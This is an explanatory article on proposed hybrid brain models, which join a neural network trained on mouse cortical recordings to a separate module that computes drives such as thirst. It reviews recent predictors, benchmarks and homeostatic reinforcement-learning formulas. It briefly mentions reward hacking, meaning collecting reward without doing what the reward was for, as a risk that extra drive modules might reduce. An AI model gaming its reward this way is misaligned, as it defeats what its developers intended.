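# Hybrid brain models: joining a cortical model trained on recordings to a separate drive module

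## What a hybrid brain model is and why anyone would build one

A hybrid brain model is a proposed computer model of a brain that joins a cortical predictor to a drive module. The cortical predictor is a neural network trained on recordings from the cortex to predict how the recorded neurons will respond. The drive module is a separate component that computes things like thirst, fear or attachment and sends the results to the predictor. Nobody appears to have built a complete hybrid model. The idea comes partly from neuroscience and partly from AI safety, where some researchers hope that a machine with human-like drives would be easier to trust than one whose drives its programmers made up.

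### The brain parts involved, by way of thirst

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and it handles much of perception, memory and planning. The hypothalamus is a small cluster of cell groups at the base of the brain that monitors the body's condition. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing and many reflexes. It also contains many of the cells that release neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons behave.

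A drive is an innate process that makes some states or outcomes matter to an animal. Thirst is one example. As a mouse loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated, and specialised cells in and beside the hypothalamus respond. A hormone from the hypothalamus makes the kidneys retain more water. The mouse also starts looking for something to drink, and water becomes more rewarding than it was an hour earlier. The cortex has a large part in the search, since the mouse has to recognise a water spout and remember where it was, but the cells that detect the change in the blood are outside the cortex.

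Thirst affects the cortex in two distinct ways. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the matching rule for hunger in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*: when the body is under-nourished, produce a sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce growth and fertility, dull pain, and so on. The sensation of hunger is a state signal, which changes what the cortex is doing now. The reward is a learning signal, which changes the cortex's connections and so what it will do next time.

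Dopamine is best known for its part in learning. As an essay in Asterisk recounts, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel a quantity from machine learning called the reward-prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the total reward the animal expects from a given situation onward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. When a thirsty mouse unexpectedly finds water, r is large, so δ is positive and the mouse becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. If a tone always comes before the water, the tone eventually produces the positive δ and the water produces almost none.

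The equation takes r as given, but the brain has to calculate it, since the same drop of water is worth a lot to a thirsty mouse and very little to a sated one. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes complains that the neuroscientists who are good at algorithms mostly study how reward signals update what the brain has learned. He wants to know how the brain calculates those signals. A drive module is an attempt to supply that calculation.

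Drives also last, so a drive module would have to hold a state over time rather than only react to the latest input. An interview in The Transmitter (2025) about the work of Ann Kennedy, a theoretical neuroscientist at the Scripps Research Institute, discusses a woman who feels no pain and reports that she has never been angry or afraid. The suggested explanation is that a mutation may make her hypothalamus less able to produce the persistent firing that sustains a motivational state. The case illustrates what the module would need to do, though a single case with a tentative explanation proves little.

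### Traces of thirst without a source of thirst

Suppose a laboratory records thousands of cortical neurons in a mouse as it watches a water spout, thirsty on some days and sated on others. Some neurons may well respond more strongly to the spout when the mouse is thirsty. We can write the cortical activity as c = f(s, h), where s is the sensory input and h is how thirsty the mouse is. The recording includes c and s but not h, because the cells that compute h are outside the cortex.

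A predictor that receives only s can at best learn an average of the dry and sated responses. If it also receives the last few seconds of cortical activity, it can detect from the pattern that the mouse is dry and carry that information forward. Its predictions will then look like the activity of a thirsty animal. But nothing in the training required it to learn how h rises as the body loses water, so there is no reason to expect its predictions to show increasing thirst if it runs for a simulated day without a drink.

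Longer recordings would help only partly. If they covered whole drinking sessions, the network might learn that a lot of licking usually comes before a loss of interest in the spout. If the spout then held salty water, the mouse would lick much the same at first but end up thirsty. The network, having learned to associate licking with satiety, may well predict that the mouse is sated.

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal causes. An emulation also implements those causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The paper's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never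 mentions, it will most likely make one up, because the diary contains too little information to determine the brain that wrote it.

Cortical recordings leave a lot out, and much of what is missing is what makes up a drive. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest single-neuron recordings in mice now reach about a million cells, roughly 1% of the brain, and work in mice concentrates on the cortex or on selected areas. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of known neuromodulatory signals, and most brain models leave neuromodulation out entirely. Recording more cortical neurons would not fill these gaps, because it would still miss activity outside the cortex and the chemical signals that current sensors can't detect.

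### Learning and steering

The case for a separate drive module depends on drives being at least roughly separate in the brain. In the best-known version of this claim in this literature, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out useless and becomes useful through experience, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is mostly innate and sets the learner's goals. On this view, the human cortex and the squirrel cortex run broadly similar learning algorithms, and humans pursue status while squirrels bury nuts largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

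In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. "Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes estimates that the learning part makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The cortex and the striatum (a deeper structure involved in selecting actions), both broadly defined, make up about 80%, and the cerebellum adds about 10%. These figures sum to about 90%, so the total is a rough estimate. An earlier post, *Inner alignment in salt-starved rats*, put the learning part at perhaps 80% of the brain's weight and left out the amygdala, which Byrnes now includes. In 2024 he moved the pallidum out of the learning part.

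Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch means only that its outputs don't help the animal until the cortex has learned something. The cortex can still have any amount of innate wiring and any number of innate learning rules. He also thinks the steering part can change with experience. One of his examples is a circuit in the rat hypothalamus that raises the animal's baseline appetite for salt if the animal keeps becoming dangerously salt-deprived. This circuit adjusts something like a single setting, while the cortex adjusts billions of connections. A drive module for thirst would probably need a few such adjustable settings.

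Byrnes claims only that a learner and a steerer have existed side by side for about half a billion years. This division can sound like the old theory of a "lizard brain" with a rational brain stacked on top, but he rejects that theory because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all its supposed layers.

Several lines of evidence fit this assumption. Some developmental researchers hold that structures below the cortex control most newborn movement. Different cortical areas are roughly similar, which also fits if one learning algorithm can specialise in sight or speech depending on its input. Several brain regions also seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale, and any circuit that receives a random mixture has to learn what it means. Byrnes admits that newborn experiments are hard to interpret, and says his confidence comes mostly from having used the assumption to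 explain many other facts without hitting a dead end. That experience is a fair reason for him to keep working from the assumption, but other people can't easily check it.

Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind contains innate specialised modules, and from anyone who thinks evolution "pretrained" the cortex. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but still calls his theory "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution built many special-purpose circuits there, but it tells us little about whether the cortex starts from nothing.

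A hybrid does not need the whole theory to be right. Its predictor copies an adult cortex, so how that cortex began matters less than whether drives are computed outside the recorded tissue and connect to it through paths a modeller can identify. If Pinker's side is right and some motivational machinery is innate to the cortex, a good predictor might already have learned part of it, and the added module could then duplicate or contradict it. Experiments on how separable drives are would therefore be more directly relevant to a hybrid than the size of the learning part.

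### The four parts

A hybrid, then, needs a predictor, a drive module, a path from the first to the second, and a path back. In symbols:

- Predictor: c(t+1) = F(c(t), s(t), m(t); θ)
- Path from cortex to drives: z(t) = R(c(t))
- Drive module: D takes h(t), b(t) and z(t), and produces h(t+1), m(t+1) and r(t+1)
- Path from drives to cortex: m enters F as an input, and r changes θ

The predictor F computes the next moment of cortical activity from the current activity c, the sensory input s and the state signal m, using learned parameters θ. The readout R is a learned mapping from cortical activity to a quantity z that the drive module D can use. D tracks the drive's level h using measurements b from a real or simulated body. It then outputs the learning signal r and the state signal m, which changes current cortical activity.

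Thirst is one example of how the loop works. When the simulated blood becomes more concentrated, b rises and D raises h. The state signal m shifts the predictor's activity towards whatever it associates with water, such as a vending machine. D has no concept of a vending machine, and Byrnes argues that the real hypothalamus and brainstem have none either, since they have no direct access to learned concepts. R therefore has to turn the cortical pattern for "about to buy a drink" into something like "water is likely soon". (In his own theory, components called Thought Assessors do this.) D can then issue a reward, and θ changes.

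An ordinary cortical predictor has only part of this. It was not trained to accept m, and its parameters typically stay fixed after training, so a builder has to add the path from drives to cortex and justify it.

The drive module can be hand-engineered or emulated. For a hand-engineered thirst module, a programmer writes rules that track the water deficit, raise it with time and exertion, lower it with drinking, and give reward in proportion to the drop. These rules might match a mouse's drinking well and still only simulate thirst. An emulated module would reproduce the causal workings of the real thirst circuit, so that blocking a particular cell type in the model had the same effect as blocking it in the animal.

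Programmers who hand-engineer the module can also give it drives that no animal has. Byrnes points out that they can write in a drive to increase a company's bank balance as easily as one found in animals, and he expects many of them to do so. An emulated module could hold only drives that some brain has. Developers could also combine the two approaches, and perhaps are likely to, because little is known about some of the circuits.

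### Where the idea comes from

The earliest explicit suggestion among the works discussed here is a short position paper by Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*. They recommend two lines of research. The first is to build realistic simulations of simple animals, starting with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and moving on to fruit flies and zebrafish. The second is to ground the goals of AI systems in the emotional systems that mammals share, which they list as play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. They hope that an AI with some of this built in would need fewer examples to learn what people value and would make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

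Sarma and colleagues also ask whether extra modules could make simulated animals less prone to reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing what the reward was for. They compare this to addiction. They end by suggesting that the work may lead to "hybrid approaches" that draw on both modern AI and simulated biology, but they give no design. The one concrete arrangement they raise is close to the reverse of the hybrid defined above, since it adds an artificial module to a simulated animal, whereas the hybrid adds drives to a trained network.

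Byrnes starts with the drives. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* he describes a "social-instinct" route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers would work out the circuits in the human hypothalamus and brainstem that underlie social and moral feeling, remove unwanted parts, such as pleasure in other people's misfortune, and install the rest in the AGI. He credits a similar plan to a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues, who would then raise the AGI in a loving human family.

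Byrnes considers drives in response to Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist who holds that a cortex by itself has no goals and is therefore harmless, like a map. Byrnes more or less accepts the premise, but replies that people were never going to stop at a cortex by itself, so the safety of the result depends on what they attach to it.

That is also a good argument for taking the hybrid seriously, but Byrnes is not proposing one. He has in mind a learner that runs a reverse-engineered version of the cortex's learning algorithm and acquires its own knowledge, whereas a cortical predictor copies an animal's cortex as it was after learning. He comes nearest to a hybrid in a footnote to the connectomics post, where he says that people might reach brain-like AGI by using fully artificial components for the parts of the brain they do not yet understand. He offers this as a reason why faithful brain emulation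 might lag behind, not as a recommendation. He would also like science to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem long before the cortex, but the hybrid's parts are being developed in the opposite order.

Other papers propose the parts separately. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists one proposal to train models on brain activity and behaviour and give them virtual bodies, and another to infer the brain's reward functions. The first could yield a predictor and the second could inform a drive module. Mitelut's *Lo-fi approaches for uploading* outlines a cheaper approximation to brain emulation, built from behavioural and neural recordings, which would also contribute to the predictor. The four-part hybrid combines these proposals. Only Sarma, Safron and Hay explicitly suggest a combination, in a single sentence.

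*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* raises an objection that applies to any such hybrid. It argues that a copied human brain would be trustworthy because it was copied, and that every gap filled in by machine learning weakens that assurance. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly drift into something else. The objection applies to the cortical predictor as well as to hand-written drives, because the predictor is entirely machine-learned. Even a faithfully emulated drive module would leave the objection to the predictor unanswered.

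## The cortical predictor and what it offers to attach to

The cortical predictor is the only one of the hybrid's four parts that laboratories have already built. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-documented example, which predicts how thousands of individual neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond while the mouse watches a video. A foundation model is a network trained on a large and varied dataset so that users can adapt it to new cases with little extra training.

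### From video to predicted activity

Wang and colleagues held each mouse's head still above a treadmill and showed the mouse videos while a microscope recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires. The clips came from action films such as *Mad Max* because movement strongly activates the mouse visual system, according to *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025). The recordings covered only excitatory neurons, which tend to make other cells more active. A camera tracked the eye and a sensor measured how fast the mouse ran.

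The model has four modules. The perspective module estimates what reached the retina. It works out the eye's rotation from the pupil's position, then traces rays of light from a model retina to the monitor. The modulation module is a small recurrent network, meaning one that carries information forward in time. It condenses running speed, pupil size and how fast the pupil is changing into eight numbers that represent how active and aroused the mouse is.

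Both modules feed the core, which does most of the model's computation. Its early layers detect patterns across the image and over short stretches of time. Its later layers are recurrent and combine those patterns with the eight numbers from the modulation module. The core outputs 512 features for each location in the visual field.

The last module turns features into neurons. Wang and colleagues call it a readout, but "neuron readout" is a safer name here, since it is not the hybrid's readout R. For each neuron it computes:

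r = exp(h · w + b)

Here r is the predicted activity, h is the list of 512 features at the location the neuron responds to, w is the neuron's own list of 512 weights, and b is a baseline. Training adjusts all four modules together to make the following loss as small as possible, summed over neurons and moments:

L = r − y log r

where y is the activity that the microscope recorded. This is the Poisson loss, a standard choice for spike counts, and it gave clearly better predictions than squared error. For any given input, the average loss is lowest when r equals the average of y. The trained model therefore estimates a neuron's average response, given the video, the gaze, the running and the pupil.

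### New mice and new stimuli

Wang and colleagues trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching video, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three modules to each of four new mice. For comparison, they trained complete models from scratch on each new mouse.

Their score is a normalised correlation. They played the same clip several times, averaged the recorded responses and the predicted ones, and correlated the two averages. They then divided the result by the highest correlation a perfect model could reach, given how noisy the neuron was. They tested the models on natural videos that were not in the training data. The models with the frozen core needed less than 30 minutes of training data to pass a median score of 0.65 in every new mouse, while those trained from scratch needed more than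 60 minutes.

The frozen core also helped with kinds of stimulus absent from all the training data, such as moving dots and drifting Gabor patches, which are small blurred sets of stripes. With 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, the models could score above 0.55 on the Gabor patches, while models trained from scratch needed over an hour of video to do as well. The fitted weights also carried some anatomical information. A simple classifier given a neuron's weights could identify which of four visual areas the neuron was in, with 68% accuracy against 25% by chance.

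An essay in The Transmitter, *Why neural foundation models work*, offers an explanation for this kind of transfer. Much of what a brain area does shows up as patterns across many neurons, and those patterns are similar in different animals doing the same thing. For a new mouse, the model then mostly needs a new mapping from the shared patterns to that mouse's cells. If thirst also changes the patterns in a similar way across mice, a connection from a drive module might transfer between animals too, but this has not been tested.

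The score provides little information about drives, because averaging over repeats removes much of the variation between showings of the same clip, where a change in the mouse's internal state would be most visible. A model could score well while missing most of thirst's effect on the visual cortex. Wang and colleagues also point out that their model covers only parts of the mouse visual system, under passive viewing.

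### More data helped, and larger models stopped helping

Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained *OmniMouse*, a larger model of the same part of the brain, on 3.1 million neurons from 73 mice over 323 recording sessions. They report a dataset of more than 150 billion neural tokens, where each token is one sample of one neuron's activity. That is about 48,000 samples per neuron, or roughly one to two hours of recording.

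OmniMouse learns by filling in blanks. During training, Willeke and colleagues hid different parts of the data, using 119 patterns of hiding, and trained the network to reconstruct what was missing. As a result, one network can do several jobs:

- forecast the next second of activity from the previous second
- predict some neurons from others recorded at the same time
- predict activity from the video, alone or together with other neural activity
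- estimate running speed, gaze and pupil size from neural activity

The score here is a correlation on single trials with no correction for noise, so its values are lower than Wang's and not comparable with them. It reflects the trial-to-trial variation that Wang's score averages out.

Willeke and colleagues varied the amount of data and the size of the network separately. Training on all 323 sessions instead of 8 improved performance on every task. For a network with 5 million parameters, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.22 when forecasting from past activity alone, and from 0.25 to 0.32 when the network also received the video. With all the data, enlarging the network from 1 million to 80 million parameters raised the correlation for forecasting from past activity alone from 0.18 to 0.25. At 300 million parameters it was still 0.25, and results on the other neural prediction tasks barely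 changed. They conclude that these models are limited by data rather than size, the reverse of the usual pattern in language models.

Training on forty times as many sessions improved the predictions steadily, but Willeke and colleagues call the gains modest. They raise the possibility that larger and richer datasets could bring sudden new abilities, by analogy with what seems to have happened in language models, but their results show no such jump. For a hybrid, the kind of data probably matters more than the amount. All of these recordings come from the visual cortex, and the only behaviour in them is spontaneous running and eye movement. Another few hundred similar sessions would improve the predictions but teach the network little about what a mouse does when it wants something.

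### Five things a drive module would need

A working hybrid needs paths to and from the drive module. It also needs to choose actions, send them to a body whose movements change what it senses, and keep learning. Current predictors offer reasonable places to attach the two paths, but little for the other three requirements.

Wang's modulation module is the obvious place to connect a drive, since it already changes the core's response to the same image. A laboratory could record mice at several levels of thirst, add water deficit as a fourth input, and refit the modules around the frozen core. Wang and colleagues have released a model fitted to one mouse, with code for fitting other mice to the same core, so the experiment would not require training a new core.

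The existing input is narrow, though. Removing the modulation module reduced accuracy by only 2.8%. Internal state may have little effect on the visual cortex, running and pupil size may be poor measures of it, or the averaged score may hide its effect. If the core stays frozen, thirst could influence it only through the routes it learned for running and arousal. Training on 2.3-second clips also did not require the recurrent layers to hold a state for hours, so the drive module would have to supply the thirst level continuously.

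The drive module would also have to connect at a point where its signals can affect the rest of the cortical model. In Wang's model the recorded neurons are only outputs, so raising one neuron's predicted activity has no effect on any other neuron. An emulated module that reproduced the real nerve fibres reaching particular cortical cells would have nothing useful to connect them to. OmniMouse is more suitable because it accepts neural activity as input. A builder could alter the activity of some neurons and see how the forecast for the others changes, but the network learned correlations between neurons, so stimulating a real cell might have a different effect.

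**Activity that can be read out** is the strongest attachment point. Both models predict the activity of individual neurons, and Wang's core also provides 512 features. Willeke and colleagues used their 80-million-parameter network to decode gaze and running speed from recorded activity, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.75. It is doubtful whether the visual cortex of a mouse passively watching films contains a usable sign that water is likely soon, so the readout would probably need recordings from other areas.

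Neither model has a component that compares possible actions and picks one. Wang's model takes running speed as an input, and OmniMouse can estimate how fast the mouse was running.

**A closed loop with a body.** In a closed loop, an action changes what the animal senses next. Wang's perspective module provides a small part of this loop, because a simulated eye movement would shift the image on the model retina. Otherwise, the mouse's actions had no effect on the video. According to The Transmitter's essay, a network might in principle learn the effects of a body from enough data, but the essay's author suspects the problem becomes intractable in practice. For example, the path from motor cortex to movement depends on attention, engagement and the state of the body, all of which vary.

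The training procedure for the published models needs recordings from a real brain, which a hybrid running by itself would not have. The hybrid would therefore need a different rule for learning after training.

### Why prediction supplies neither choice nor learning

Recording the motor areas as well may not make up for the lack of an action selector. A predictor of those areas would predict the activity that precedes a movement, and a builder could pass that activity to a simulated body. This might produce lifelike movement for a while. But the training loss favors accurate averages, and when two actions are possible, their average can be useless as an action.

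Suppose a mouse at a junction turns left on 70% of trials and right on 30%, and nothing in the predictor's input distinguishes the two cases. A neuron that fires at 10 spikes per second before left turns and is silent before right turns averages 7. The loss is lowest when the model predicts 7, but the neuron never fires at that rate. The builder could make the model sample one of the two patterns instead of averaging them, but the model would then turn left 70% of the time even if the water had moved to the right. The loss, r − y log r, does not measure whether a turn was good for the mouse, so the drive module has no quantity to adjust when water becomes more valuable.

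The builder could go further and train the model to copy recorded behaviour in many situations, including different levels of thirst. That would bring it closer to selecting actions. But the model's own mistakes would then carry it into situations that the recorded animals never entered. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (Park, de Polavieja and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of training on fixed recordings. A slightly wrong turn changes the next image, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors accumulate.

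Lifelong learning fails because the training loss requires recorded activity, which isn't available once the hybrid is running. During training, the Poisson loss compares the prediction r with the recorded activity y, and the difference determines how each parameter should change. If the simulated mouse later finds water in a new place, no recording exists of how a real cortex would have changed in response, so the loss can't be computed.

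A reward from the drive module could replace y as the training signal, and machine learning has many methods for that. But Wang's parameters are filter weights and memory gates, which do not correspond to particular synapses. Changing them to increase reward might make the system better at finding water but worse at predicting cortical activity. Recording a mouse while it learns would help only if the modeller also worked out the rule behind the changes, because a network that predicts activity before and after learning could have memorised both.

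Park and colleagues propose training a model on recordings, then gradually placing it in a simulated body and environment, and finally optimising it for both the recordings and the behaviour. They say that no existing method provides the whole framework. The second stage also has a gap, they say, because researchers don't have access to the objectives that guide an animal, including its bodily needs and social motivations. A drive module would be one way to fill that gap, so the hybrid fits their plan. It would also share the plan's unsolved problems, since the simulated body and surroundings would have to resemble those that shaped the real nervous system.

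### Models that include recordings from below the cortex

Several recent models use recordings from much more of the brain, which weakens the objection that predictors leave out everything below the cortex. But these models do less to supply the missing drives than their coverage suggests.

The broadest mouse dataset among them is in *BrainWideBench*, a benchmark by Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026), with more than 600 hours of recordings from 276 brain regions in 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen and received water when they were right. Andre and colleagues compared existing methods on 13 mice held back from the main training. The best method identified whether a trial was rewarded with about 90% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This is encouraging for a readout, because a thirst module would need a signal of whether water arrived.

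Forecasting was much harder. The best model forecast only 200 milliseconds of activity and explained about 18% of the deviance, where 0% is no better than assuming each neuron's average firing rate and 100% is perfect prediction. Sparse, noisy firing limits how high this score can go, so 18% is better than it sounds. No single method did well at everything, and the forecasting models needed some further fitting to each new recording.

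The way the benchmark splits its data could also conceal the effects of thirst. Andre and colleagues found neural prediction especially difficult when they trained models on the early part of a session and tested them on the late part, possibly because the recording no longer followed the same neurons reliably. They therefore alternated training and test data in five-minute blocks. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it gives every model training examples from throughout the session. A mouse earning water probably becomes less thirsty as the session goes on, and this test would not show whether a model trained on recordings of a thirsty mouse could predict the activity of a sated one. None of the benchmark's eight behavioural variables measures thirst either.

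A different approach is to infer activity in the regions that an experiment did not record. In *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, NeuroPaint, on recordings from mice with different but overlapping sets of recorded regions. During training, they hid some of the recorded regions and had the network reconstruct their activity from the rest. The trained model estimated activity in regions that had not been recorded in a given mouse better than the alternatives they tried.

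To add a hypothalamus to cortical recordings, Xia and colleagues' network would first need recordings from other animals that cover both the hypothalamus and the cortex. Their two datasets each covered eight areas, including parts of the thalamus, striatum and midbrain, but none in the hypothalamus. Even with hypothalamic recordings, the network could infer a mouse's thirst only after the thirst had affected the recorded regions.

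Larval zebrafish come closest to complete coverage, because their brains are small and transparent enough to record almost whole. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) contains about two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model trained on these data that predicts future frames of brain activity directly from the microscope video. The model has no simulated body, and it doesn't model how the fish's visual input affects the brain or how the brain moves the tail.

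*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports predicting each neuron's spike probability at the next time step with an average error below 0.02. A model that always predicted near zero might also have a small average error if most neurons are silent at most moments, so the paper's examples of predictions following individual cells are more persuasive than the error figure. The model typically works from the last four seconds of activity, which is far too short to show how hunger built up since the fish last ate.

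## Drive modules written by hand

The most direct way to supply the drives that a cortical predictor lacks is to write them as a formula. Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) introduced such a formula for bodily needs by combining two older ideas. They developed the theory further in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

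Homeostasis is the regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Older theories of homeostasis described how an animal corrects a deviation, but not how it learns which actions will correct it. Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward by trial and error, explained how an animal learns actions but took the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin used homeostasis to define the reward.

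### Reward as a fall in drive

The internal state H is a list of bodily quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as water, glucose and temperature. Each has a set point h*ᵢ, its ideal value. The drive measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

D is a single number here, not the drive module as a whole. The exponents n and m control how strongly large deviations count and how the needs combine. If an action brings an outcome K, which might be a few units of water, the state changes from H to H + K. The reward is the resulting fall in drive:

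r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = m = 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point. A mouse with a thirst deficit of 4 and a hunger deficit of 3 has a drive of √(16 + 9) = 5. Drinking one unit lowers the drive to √(9 + 9), or about 4.24, and gives a reward of about 0.76. Eating one unit lowers it to √(16 + 4), or about 4.47, and gives a reward of about 0.53, so the mouse should drink first. If it keeps drinking, the next three units give rewards of about 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16. A fifth unit takes the mouse past the set point for water. With hunger still at 3, this raises the drive from 3 to √10, for a reward of about −0.16.

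Although the mouse is only drinking, its hunger lowers what it earns. Without the hunger, each of the first four units would have earned a full 1. In experiments, food deprivation similarly weakens an animal's responses for water, and thirst weakens its responses for food.

The example also shows a weakness of n = m = 2. A mouse that was thirsty but not hungry would value every sip equally until it was sated. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper therefore uses n > m > 1, so that water is worth more to a thirstier animal even when thirst is its only need. (The 2011 paper swaps n and m, which would have the opposite effect.) This choice also makes the simulated animal avoid risk. It prefers a steady supply of food to an erratic one with the same average, because one large deficit raises the drive more than several small ones.

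### Why making yourself thirsty doesn't pay

An obvious worry about rewarding relief is that the agent might create needs in order to relieve them. Keramati and Gutkin prove that under their definition this is a losing strategy. Write D₀ for the starting drive, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on, with γ as the discount on later rewards. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

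Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once as a loss and once, discounted, as a gain. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The bracket on the right is the total discounted drive. Since D₀ is fixed, the agent can increase its reward only by keeping its drive low, so maximising reward and staying close to the set points are the same task.

The proof requires discounting. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can move its drive from 5 to 3 to 0, or from 5 to 8 to 0. The first route earns 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 and the second earns −3 + 0.9 × 8 = 4.2. Without discounting, both would earn 5, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the first.

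An agent that maximises this reward also learns to act before a need arises. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, rats repeatedly received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents learned the same response from the drive formula. In a simpler version with a cue for cold, Keramati and Gutkin show that if γ is close to 1, the best policy is to warm up by half the expected drop. An agent expecting to lose two degrees first warms to one degree above its set point, so the drop leaves it only one degree below.

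The simulated agents mostly avoided dangerous extremes too, without having to experience them first. Keramati and Gutkin started agents 30 units from the set point and let them move one unit up or down at each step. One agent stayed within 40 units of the set point for a million steps. Among 100,000 agents taking 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. However, the formula doesn't specify a lethal deviation. If 50 units had been fatal, at least one of those agents would have died, so a programmer who knows of a lethal limit would need to add it.

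### Taste as an estimate

Water takes time to reach the blood, but dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected drink at once. The 2014 model therefore calculates reward from an estimate of the outcome's effect, K̂, based on taste and other senses. The true effect, K, still determines how the body's state changes.

This explains a puzzling result from a 1969 experiment by McFarland. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and made a yellow key deliver water, by mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked more slowly as their thirst faded. The second group never adopted the yellow key, although the water would have relieved their thirst equally well. In the model, water that the agent can't taste has K̂ = 0, so it earns no reward.

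*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to salt. Dopamine responses to salt depend on both its taste and the animal's need for sodium.

Using this estimate weakens the proof, which now holds only if K̂ is right on average. On this account, animals seek saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, because its taste makes K̂ too large. Real brains seem to partly correct this kind of error. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) highlights a 2022 study by Grove and colleagues, who found a hypothalamic pathway that signals fluid balance to the dopamine system and showed that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate them better. A hand-written thirst module should probably copy this arrangement, with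 a quick estimate from the tongue and a slower correction from the simulated blood.

### A hypothalamus for a simulated robot

The formula doesn't specify how a network might compute a drive or how the result should reach the rest of a brain model. In *Motivational modulation of consummatory behaviour and learning in a robot model*, Jimenez-Rodriguez and Prescott (2023) built a small working example. They gave a layered model of the hypothalamus to a simulated MiRo-e, an animal-like robot. The robot moved freely around a circular arena and had to find the food.

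The robot has one need, hunger. A variable u, standing for the hormone ghrelin, follows the equation

τ du/dt = α(1 − u) − u·r(t)

where r(t) is the food obtained, α sets how quickly hunger builds up and τ sets the overall timescale. Without food, u climbs towards 1, and eating brings it down.

The top layer of the module compares neurons that respond to u with neurons that fire at a constant rate. Hunger cells become active if the first group outweighs the second, and satiety cells become active otherwise, so the constant rate works as a set point. In the middle layer, hunger produces an approach signal and satiety an avoid signal. The bottom layer contains dopamine cells and a group of cells that inhibit them. The avoid signal excites the inhibitory cells, while the approach signal quiets them, which releases dopamine.

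Dopamine then affects a controller modelled on the hippocampus and striatum. The controller has 100 place cells, which fire at particular positions in the arena, and 72 action cells, which represent directions of travel. Dopamine scales the firing of the action cells, so hunger strengthens the robot's tendency to follow the directions it has learned. Dopamine also flips a separate group of cells between two stable states, so the robot changes abruptly from exploring to seeking food. Besides dopamine, which acts as a state signal, the module sends the controller a learning signal modelled on the neuromodulator acetylcholine, which switches learning on and off.

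Over a run of 300,000 steps, the robot learned where the food was. It went there when hungry, explored elsewhere when sated, and kept its hormone level from reaching the maximum. With learning switched off, it ate only when it came across the food by accident, and it was hungry most of the time.

This shows that the parts can work together, but not that the layered design is better than a simpler one. The results are plots of hormone levels and paths, with no success rates, and the only baseline is the same model without learning. A rule that sent the robot to the last known food whenever u passed a threshold might have worked as well. Jimenez-Rodriguez and Prescott think their design could accommodate several needs, but they tested only one, so they didn't observe how hunger and thirst would compete.

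The controller also received the robot's exact coordinates, and no part of it came from brain recordings. Its layers are named after brain regions, but the module counts as hand-engineered because its designers chose parameters that made the learning signal switch at the right moments.

### A drive with no bodily need behind it

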